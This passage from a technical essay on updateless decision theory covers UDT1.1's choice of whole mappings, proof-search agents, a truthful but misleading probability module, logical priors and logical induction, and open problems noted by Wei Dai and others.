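The agent learns from the input "heads" that the coin didn't land tails, but it doesn't use this to remove the tails balance from utility(). A programmer who wanted the agent to update on the coin would give it a program that returns only the heads balance. The search would then find 0 for paying and 100 for refusing, and the agent would refuse. The search is the same in both cases, so the agent is updateless because of the program it tries to maximize.

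cousin_it describes counterfactual mugging in similar terms. There are two universes with fixed weights, the decision has consequences in both, and the agent compares the weighted sums. The agent has no need to discard universes that its input rules out. If the choice has no effect on a program, that program adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output, so it can't change which output is best. Dai concludes that the algorithm can ignore such programs without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

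Dai doesn't show his predictor's code. He says only that the agent should pay if paying makes the favorable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With his numbers, the increase in probability has to be more than 0.01, because paying costs an average of 50 dollars (100 dollars half the time) and gains an average of 5,000 dollars times that increase. A search that only records what it can prove can't express that a prediction is slightly more likely. It needs a proof of what predictor() returns for each action.

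The agent may also prove too much about the predictor. Suppose predictor() is a proof search with a small bound, and the agent can prove outright what it returns. If the prediction is favorable, paying yields 5,050 and refusing yields 5,100. If it is unfavorable, paying yields 50 and refusing yields 100. The agent refuses in both cases, so if PA is sound, the predictor can't have proved that the agent pays, and the agent ends up with 100. It takes both boxes for the same reason when it can simulate its predictor in Newcomb's problem.

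### Choosing a whole mapping

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's output matters only for the input "heads". If a world depends on the agent's outputs for several inputs, UDT1 can fail to coordinate with itself. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets it choose between 10 and 20 dollars. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way:

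```
def utility():
    if agent("heads") == agent("tails"):
        return agent("heads")
    return 0
```

The best plan is to say 20 on both sides, but UDT1 considers one input at a time. Suppose the agent sees heads, and its mathematical intuition gives probability r that it would say 10 on tails, whatever it says now. Saying 10 is then worth 10r, and saying 20 is worth 20(1 − r), so the agent says 10 if r is more than 2/3. If it sees tails and gives the same probability to saying 10 on heads, it also says 10. Its expectation is correct in both cases, but it gets 10 dollars instead of 20.

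A proof search that goes input by input has a related problem. To prove that agent("heads") = 20 implies utility() = 20, it must also show that agent("tails") = 20. In Newcomb's problem, the proof could copy the run c from one call to the next because the two calls were identical. Here the inputs differ, so the proof can't reuse the run on "heads" for "tails". Unless PA has a short proof that the two runs agree, the search finds no theorem about either action.

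Dai had found the flaw himself, with an example in which the agent must not agree with itself. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets 10 dollars if they choose differently. Dai argued as follows:

1. Suppose that choosing A on input 1 implies choosing A on input 2. By symmetry, choosing B on input 1 implies choosing B on input 2. Both options are worth nothing, which is clearly the wrong answer.
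2. Suppose instead that choosing A on input 1 implies choosing B on input 2. By symmetry, choosing B on input 1 implies choosing A on input 2. Both options are worth the same, so the first copy may as well choose A. But the second copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and both get nothing.

McAllister disputed whether this counts against UDT1 and produced an M with which the two copies choose differently. This M led Nesov to object.

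Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs without considering the input it received. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition becomes M(f, E), the probability that the programs run as E describes if the algorithm implements f. The values must again add up to 1 for each f. The algorithm computes the expected utility of every mapping, finds the best one, f*, and returns f*(X) on input X. It needs to do the calculation only once if it remembers f*.

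For the proof search, the premise of a consequence statement now specifies the output for every input. With two inputs and two outputs there are 2 × 2 = 4 mappings. In the coin problem, each has a genuine proof that only follows the code of utility():

| On heads | On tails | utility() |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent proves that `agent("heads") = 20 and agent("tails") = 20 implies utility() = 20`, and returns 20 whichever side it sees. The proof doesn't need to show that the two runs agree, because the premise gives both outputs.

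The argument that the best theorem is true carries over, as long as the search doesn't depend on the input:

1. The agent goes through the same list of proofs on every input, so it picks the same mapping f every time.
2. On each input X, it returns f(X). So it does implement f, and the premise of the chosen theorem is true.
3. With finitely many inputs, PA can prove this by checking each run. The rest of the argument is the same as for a single action.

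Step 1 also solves Dai's copying problem. Two mappings are equally good there: A on 1 and B on 2, or B on 1 and A on 2. Both copies have to choose the same mapping, and they do because they run the same search in the same order.

*A different angle on UDT* defines this kind of search as a function GlobalUDT(E, A), where E describes the environment and A the agent. It works like Soares and Fallenstein's UDT(E, A), except that for each outcome it goes through strategies (mappings from observations to actions) instead of single actions.

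With k outputs and n inputs there are kⁿ mappings, so a yes-or-no choice on ten inputs already has 1,024. If the input to the same choice is a string of 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the number of mappings has 315,653 digits. A table of one such mapping has more than a million entries, so the bound N would have to be larger than that for a proof even to state a theorem about it. In the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov suggested that the agent could produce a program with parameters as its decision. A short program can describe a mapping with a very large number of inputs, but then the search covers only mappings that have short programs.

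A mapping can also reproduce ordinary learning from evidence. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI must give the probability that the ball will be red. Its input is the list of colors drawn so far, and its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up.

For example, a smaller urn with one ball of each color gives the agent three possible inputs, which are no draws yet, red drawn, and white drawn. If the agent may answer only 0, 1/2 or 1, there are 3³ = 27 mappings from inputs to answers. The best one answers 1/2 at first, then 0 after red and 1 after white. It scores −1 in either order of drawing, while a mapping that always answers 1/2 scores −2. So the agent behaves as if it updated on the first ball, but it only compared complete mappings over both possible orders.

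In Dai's urn, the best prediction is always the share of red balls among those remaining. These predictions give each of the 252 equally likely color sequences a total score of −log₂ 252, or about −7.98, the number at the end of his sample run. Dai also suggested a crude approximation in which the AI generates random functions from color lists to predictions, computes the average score of each, and keeps the best. This method already searches over whole mappings, though his 2009 algorithm chose one output at a time. He later explained that he had assumed the two methods would give the same result.

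### Whether the search counts as UDT

A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* accepted Slepnev's program as a formalization of updateless decision theory but didn't see how it formalized Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. *Controlling Constant Programs* calls Slepnev's earlier program for the Prisoner's Dilemma an explicit "proof-of-the-concept" algorithm. Nesov thought the earlier program was important because it showed that an agent can find the proofs it needs in a nontrivial game.

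A few months later, in the discussion of the cousin_it post, Nesov denied that the search was an implementation of UDT in the full sense, because it doesn't deal with all possible programs or with a universal prior, which weights every program and gives shorter ones more weight. He would count it if UDT included his own ambient decision theory, which drops the probabilities. Slepnev answered that the universal prior was never part of UDT proper. He wrote that UDT can run on any prior, and that Dai had used small, specialized ones for his toy problems. Nesov replied that those problems used no priors, only one definition of utility.

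The counterfactual mugging program suggests that Slepnev was right about small cases. One utility() can include a finite list of programs with fixed weights, as it did the two coin results, but it can't include all programs, because many of them never stop and a utility() that had to run them all would never return a number. Dai went further and proposed that a general decision theory should by default allow for preferences over all mathematical structures. The proof search can only handle the structures that PA can describe and prove things about.

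Nesov also thought that a mathematical intuition should take the agent's program A and the world program X and return the probability of the statement "if A behaves like program B, then X behaves like program Y." B stands for a possible strategy and Y for a possible course of events. The proof search is the special case in which the mathematical intuition gives probability 1 to the implications it has proved and ignores the rest.

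This reading conflicts with McAllister's sum condition if "if" means the material conditional. Suppose the module's information rules out A behaving like B. Then the implication is true for every Y, so an accurate module gives each implication probability 1, and the sum equals the number of possible courses of events. Keeping the sum at 1 requires either uncertainty about what the agent will do or a stricter kind of "if". The proof-based agent has this uncertainty because it has no short proof of its own action. By contrast, LessWrong describes a UDT agent as having some knowledge of its actions, just as people know that they are unlikely to walk straight into a wall, and as using its probabilities for its own behavior as an important input to its calculation.

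In McAllister's view, even access to source code is not part of the formalism. He believes Dai generally assumes the module can read the programs. But a UDT1 algorithm only needs to know enough about them to assign probabilities to their histories, and Dai never explained how the module works. On this view, the proof search is one way to obtain M, and a table written by hand would be another. The advantage of the search is that someone can check where its numbers came from.

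One participant in the 2010 thread doubted that a general module could ever come with such a guarantee. After Dai explained the idea to him, he concluded that it "cannot work". He argued that proving that an agent with such a module chooses well would take far too many assumptions about the module's good behavior, and that human mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy them. Another comment pointed out that a completely truthful module can still steer the agent to a bad action, as the supplier in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* does with valid proofs. The exhaustive search needs only a few assumptions, such as the consistency of PA and a large enough N.

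## Using probabilities in place of proofs

The agent can't sensibly evaluate an action if it finds no theorem about it. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to happen in worlds that involve chance, and in worlds where Peano arithmetic (PA) is too weak to prove the theorems the agent needs, which may be the case if other agents are searching for proofs about it. Levine adds that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about the program's behavior before any proof is available. Dai's mathematical intuition module would give the agent a probability in all these cases.

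Benja Fallenstein ran into the problem while trying to model an AI that decides whether to rewrite its own code. Such an AI always works close to the limit of what it can prove, so it routinely lacks theorems it needs. Fallenstein also suspected that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility over some set of probabilities would accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

### A truthful module that misleads

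In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Fallenstein considered an agent that calls a function probability() instead of looking for a proof, as Slepnev's agent does. The possible actions and utilities each form a finite list.

```
def agent():
    value = {}
    for a in actions:
        value[a] = 0
        for u in outcomes:
            p = probability("agent() = a implies utility() = u")
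            value[a] = value[a] + p * u
    return the a with the largest value[a]
```

Someone has to decide which probability() functions are good ones. Fallenstein had once thought that we could score them by how much probability they give to false statements, and then found a counterexample. The world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2:

```
def utility():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 1000
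    return 5
```

Here are two modules for this world, with listed outcomes of 1,000, 5 and 1. The two 99% figures in the last column are Fallenstein's, and the other numbers complete the example.

| Statement | Sensible module | Misleading module |
|---|---|---|
| agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1,000 | 99% | 0% |
| agent() = 1 implies utility() = 5 | 1% | 1% |
| agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1 | 0% | 99% |
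| agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| agent() = 2 implies utility() = 5 | 99% | 99% |
| agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Value of action 1 | 990.05 | 1.04 |
| Value of action 2 | 4.96 | 4.96 |

With the sensible module, the agent returns 1 and receives 1,000. All three statements about action 2 are then true, because their premise is false. Of the statements about action 1, the second and third are false, and the module assigned them a combined probability of 1%.

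With the misleading module, the agent returns 2 and receives 5. Now all three statements about action 1 are true, including the one that it yields 1. The false statements are that action 2 yields 1,000 and that it yields 1, and the module assigned them a total probability of 1%. So the two modules get the same score, although one earns the agent 200 times as much as the other.

The only constraint on the misleading module is how it assigns its last 1% of probability. If it had assigned that 1% to a value of 1,000 for action 1, the action's expected value would have been 10.99, and the agent would have taken it.

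Short proofs let us tell the two modules apart. In this world, the code of utility() gives a short proof that action 1 yields 1,000, and the proof is the same whatever the agent does. "Action 1 yields 1" is true only if the agent doesn't take action 1, and the misleading module's own probabilities cause the agent not to take it. We can identify that module because it gives 0% to a statement with a short proof.

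A module that meets that standard could still produce the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof. For example, it could give 100% to "action 1 yields 1,000" and 99% to "action 1 yields 1". Both statements can be true only if the agent doesn't return 1, so a module with consistent probabilities must also give at least 99% to agent() ≠ 1.

### Conditioning on an action

Fallenstein's comment treats the probabilities for one action as adding up, since the action can't lead to two different utilities. This is right for the utilities but not for the implications. For the material conditional,

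**P(a implies u) = P(not a) + P(a and u).**

The three outcomes in the example add up to 1,006. The value of an action is therefore 1,006 times the probability that the agent won't take it, plus the sum of each u times P(a and u). An action that the agent almost certainly won't take gets a value close to 1,006, which is more than any of the three outcomes.

Suppose the module knows exactly what each action yields and is 99.9% sure that the agent will return 1. Then action 1 has the value 0.001 × 1,006 + 0.999 × 1,000 = 1,000.006, and action 2 has the value 0.999 × 1,006 + 0.001 × 5 = 1,004.999. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5.

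We can avoid this by using conditional probabilities:

**P(u given a) = P(a and u) / P(a).**

These probabilities add up to 1 for each action, as McAllister's definition requires, and in the example they give the values 1,000 and 5. Benson-Tilsen describes a probabilistic form of updateless decision theory (UDT) that works this way. The agent has a probability distribution over complete theories of the world. For each policy π, it conditions this distribution on "my algorithm always follows policy π", and it then picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

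As with evidential decision theory in a deterministic world, the formula fails because P(a) is zero for every action but one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*, using a digit of π as an example. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then any true statement, such as 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The output of agent() is also a logical fact, so a perfect reasoner is certain of it too.

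Even a less perfect agent can run into trouble if it knows a lot about its own probabilities. Benson-Tilsen points out that it may calculate the expected utilities of some actions and conclude that it won't take certain others. The counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action with probability zero. But in a framework that Paul Christiano and three co-authors drafted in 2013, this rule might only give such an action an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The quotient then depends on equally tiny quantities in the numerator.

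### A small chance of every action

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked whether it would help to give the agent a very low probability of choosing at random, so that no action would have probability zero. Slepnev replied that people on the decision theory mailing list had already discussed this, and that the copies of the agent would need correlated random numbers, which is not very realistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

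We can see the difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that agent() normally returns 2, taking both boxes, but with probability p it picks 1 or 2 by a fair coin toss. If both calls to agent() use the same toss, the real choice always matches the prediction. One box then yields 1,000,000 and both boxes yield 1,000, so the comparison correctly favors one box.

If each call makes its own toss, a real choice of 1 indicates nothing about the prediction, which is still 1 with probability p/2. With p = 1%, the averages are:

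| Agent's normal action | Chance that the prediction is 1 | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| both boxes | 0.5% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| one box | 99.5% | 995,000 | 996,000 |

For every p, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one box in each row, so the agent has become a causal decision theorist.

The reader then changed the proposal so that no agent really acts at random. Instead, the agent's proofs would assume that each agent has a small probability p of being a different program that chooses at random, and the agent would look for conditional probabilities that approach 1 as p approaches 0. The reader calculated that taking one box would lead to a million with probability 1 − p/2. Slepnev agreed that this works if the two calls in Newcomb's problem always change together, but he thought that assumption too strong and doubted that independent changes would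 work. The table supports his doubt, because for an agent that normally takes both boxes, the probability of a million given one box is p/2, which approaches 0.

Slepnev also objected more generally to relying on the agent's fuzzy reasoning. He wanted a "crisp" solution because he was trying to define optimization mathematically, not yet to build a good optimizer.

### A prior over logical worlds

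In August 2012, Fallenstein proposed a module with a complete definition. The idea came from reading a paper by the logician Haim Gaifman about reasoning with limited resources. The module works as follows:

1. Take all sentences of PA with fewer than 3^^^3 symbols. (3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below.)
2. Define a logical world as any way of labeling each of these sentences true or false.
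3. Go through the first 4^^^^4 theorems of PA, a far larger number still, and discard every world that one of them refutes.
4. Give the remaining worlds equal probability. The probability of a sentence is the share of them in which its label is "true".

Most of the remaining worlds are logically impossible, but the theorems in step 3 don't rule them out. These worlds give the module something to condition on when it considers actions that the agent won't take.

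A miniature version has only four sentences: agent() = 1, agent() = 2, utility() = 1,000 and utility() = 5. Marking each one true or false gives 16 possible worlds. If the theorems show only that each program returns exactly one of its two values, four of these worlds remain. Each action leads to 1,000 in half of its worlds, so both have an expected utility of 502.5. If the theorems also include the two consequence statements from the code of utility(), two worlds remain, and the actions are worth 1,000 and 5. The module agrees with the proof search when the search succeeds, and otherwise gives the agent an average utility for each action.

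Fallenstein's decision algorithm chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, as UDT1.1 does. The programmer also gives it a list of possible physical worlds with their probabilities, so it can handle chance as well as logical uncertainty. Before it compares any mappings, it applies the chicken rule to those with probability zero. If PA is sound, it never has to:

1. One of the logical worlds labels every sentence correctly. No theorem refutes it, so it remains after step 3.
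2. Suppose the agent follows a mapping that has probability zero. Then "the agent follows this mapping" is true.
3. The sentence has the label "true" in the correct world, so its probability is above zero, which contradicts line 2.

Every mapping therefore has a positive probability, and all the conditional probabilities exist. For each physical world, they add up to 1, provided PA can quickly prove that the world's program stops with one of the listed utilities. Fallenstein's prior thus gives the entire function M that Dai left unspecified, computed from the programs' code.

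Fallenstein chose equal probabilities "for lack of a better idea" and admitted to not knowing much about the properties of the result. A reader asked whether the probabilities settle down as the module goes through more theorems, and whether they depend on how one encodes the statements. They do settle down, because there are finitely many worlds, and PA either refutes a given world after finitely many steps or never does.

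A small case suggests that the probabilities depend on which sentences are included. If two sentences, A and B, are unsettled and the theorems show only that B implies A, three worlds remain. A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. Adding a third unsettled sentence that also implies A raises A's probability to 4/5. The third sentence is no evidence for A, since nobody has any reason to think it is true.

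The method is also too slow to use. The algorithm always stops, but the number of possibilities it has to consider is 2 to the power of the number of sentences, and step 1 alone involves more sentences than any computer could list.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* replaces the fixed prior with probabilities that improve over time. Its algorithm gives every sentence a price each day, while a slow process lists theorems of PA one after another. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the price as that of a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%.

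The prices must meet the logical induction criterion. Roughly, this means that no trader can earn unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount, if a program can compute the trader's strategy in polynomial time. The 2016 paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion and proves many consequences of it. For example, if nobody has a quick way to predict some very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents long before the algorithm can compute the digits.

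Another consequence is close to McAllister's condition that the values of M add up to 1. Suppose PA proves that exactly one of several sentences is true. If their prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.10, and later pay out $1 on the true one. A trader who could do this again and again would earn unlimited profits, so the sums must approach 1 over a long sequence of such cases. In a decision problem, this applies to the sentences "agent() = a and utility() = u" for every u, together with "agent() ≠ a".

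The shares also have to cover sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proofs, it would be a market in provability. Shares in "PA is consistent" and in its negation would then both be worthless if PA is sound. Logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems proved so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These assignments resemble Fallenstein's logical worlds. Valuing shares this way keeps the price of "PA is consistent" from approaching 0 or 1. An agent could use that price in Slepnev's example, where each action pays an extra dollar if anyone proves PA inconsistent.

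Logical induction therefore supplies the part of Dai's module that estimates how likely an unsettled statement is, but its estimates for actions that the agent won't take are unreliable. If the agent returns 2, PA proves this, so the probability assigned to "agent() = 1" falls to 0 in the long run. A conditional probability given action 1 is then one small number divided by another. If "agent() = 1" has probability 0.001 and the assigned probabilities may be off by 0.001, the quotient can be anything between 0 and 1.

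The criterion also guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether an algorithm meets it, and they illustrate this by ruining all the prices on the 23rd day. We could instead replace that day's prices with Fallenstein's misleading numbers, and an agent that made its only decision on day 23 would take the 5. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their algorithm is "not a decision-making algorithm" and that its guarantees hold only in the long run.

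### Learning from repeated decisions

An agent that faces many decisions can test its beliefs about an action by taking it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) builds a theory of choice on this idea. The theory drops the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, because that assumption leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. Roughly, the agent must instead test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards.

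Under this requirement, the misleading module would fail. One hypothesis recommends action 1 and predicts a reward of 1,000. The agent eventually tests it, receives 1,000, and has a reason to follow it again. If the predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem also foresees the tests, they confirm a hypothesis that predicts a million for taking one box and refute one that predicts 1,001,000 for taking both. If the predictor can't foresee the tests, the agent faces the same problem as with independent coin tosses.

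This provides a way to correct the module's estimates from experience, but it does not help with a decision the agent makes only once, as in Dai's original examples.

### Which stage of reasoning to decide from

Counterfactual mugging raises a further problem when a logical fact replaces the coin toss. Suppose Omega asks for 100 dollars if the trillionth digit of π is odd. An agent that is 50% sure of the digit can compare the averages as before and pay. If it first computes the digit and finds it odd, it refuses, like an agent that updates on the coin. "Logical updatelessness" is the idea that the agent should choose its policy using the probabilities it had before the computation. It is hard to say how long before, because early probabilities may be as poor as those on day 23 and late ones already include the answer.

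Choosing early also creates a race between agents. In the game about dividing 10 dollars, a player who commits to 9 before reasoning about the other player can expect a cautious opponent to accept 1. If both players commit to 9, they both get nothing. The race takes place in what decision theorists call logical time, the order in which reasoners work things out.

Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists both difficulties among the open problems, along with how to define the "if" in "if my algorithm returned this" and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions. Dai, who had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He explained that UDT had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew the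 rest would stay open for so long.

A more hopeful commenter had spent several months with a colleague named Abram, evidently Abram Demski, formalizing logical updatelessness with logical inductors. They had built what the commenter called "the obvious UDT algorithms" and run into some of the problems on Dai's list, including the race to commit and the meaning of "if".

Another commenter thought that Dai's problems reduce to questions within infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis may leave part of the environment's behavior unspecified and the agent relies only on what it can guarantee. The agent tries the most optimistic hypothesis first and works down, much as Soares and Fallenstein's rule starts from the best outcome. The commenter expected two agents that are similar enough to end up cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they aren't exact copies, while very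 different ones might both defect. The commenter had not published this work and corrected some of the claims during the discussion. Dai replied that he still regarded most of the problems as "wide open".

In September 2026, Levine still recommended logical induction for an agent that must act before it has a proof. His example is the probability that the opponent cooperates. To choose an action, the agent also needs that probability given that it cooperates and given that it defects, though it will take only one of those actions.
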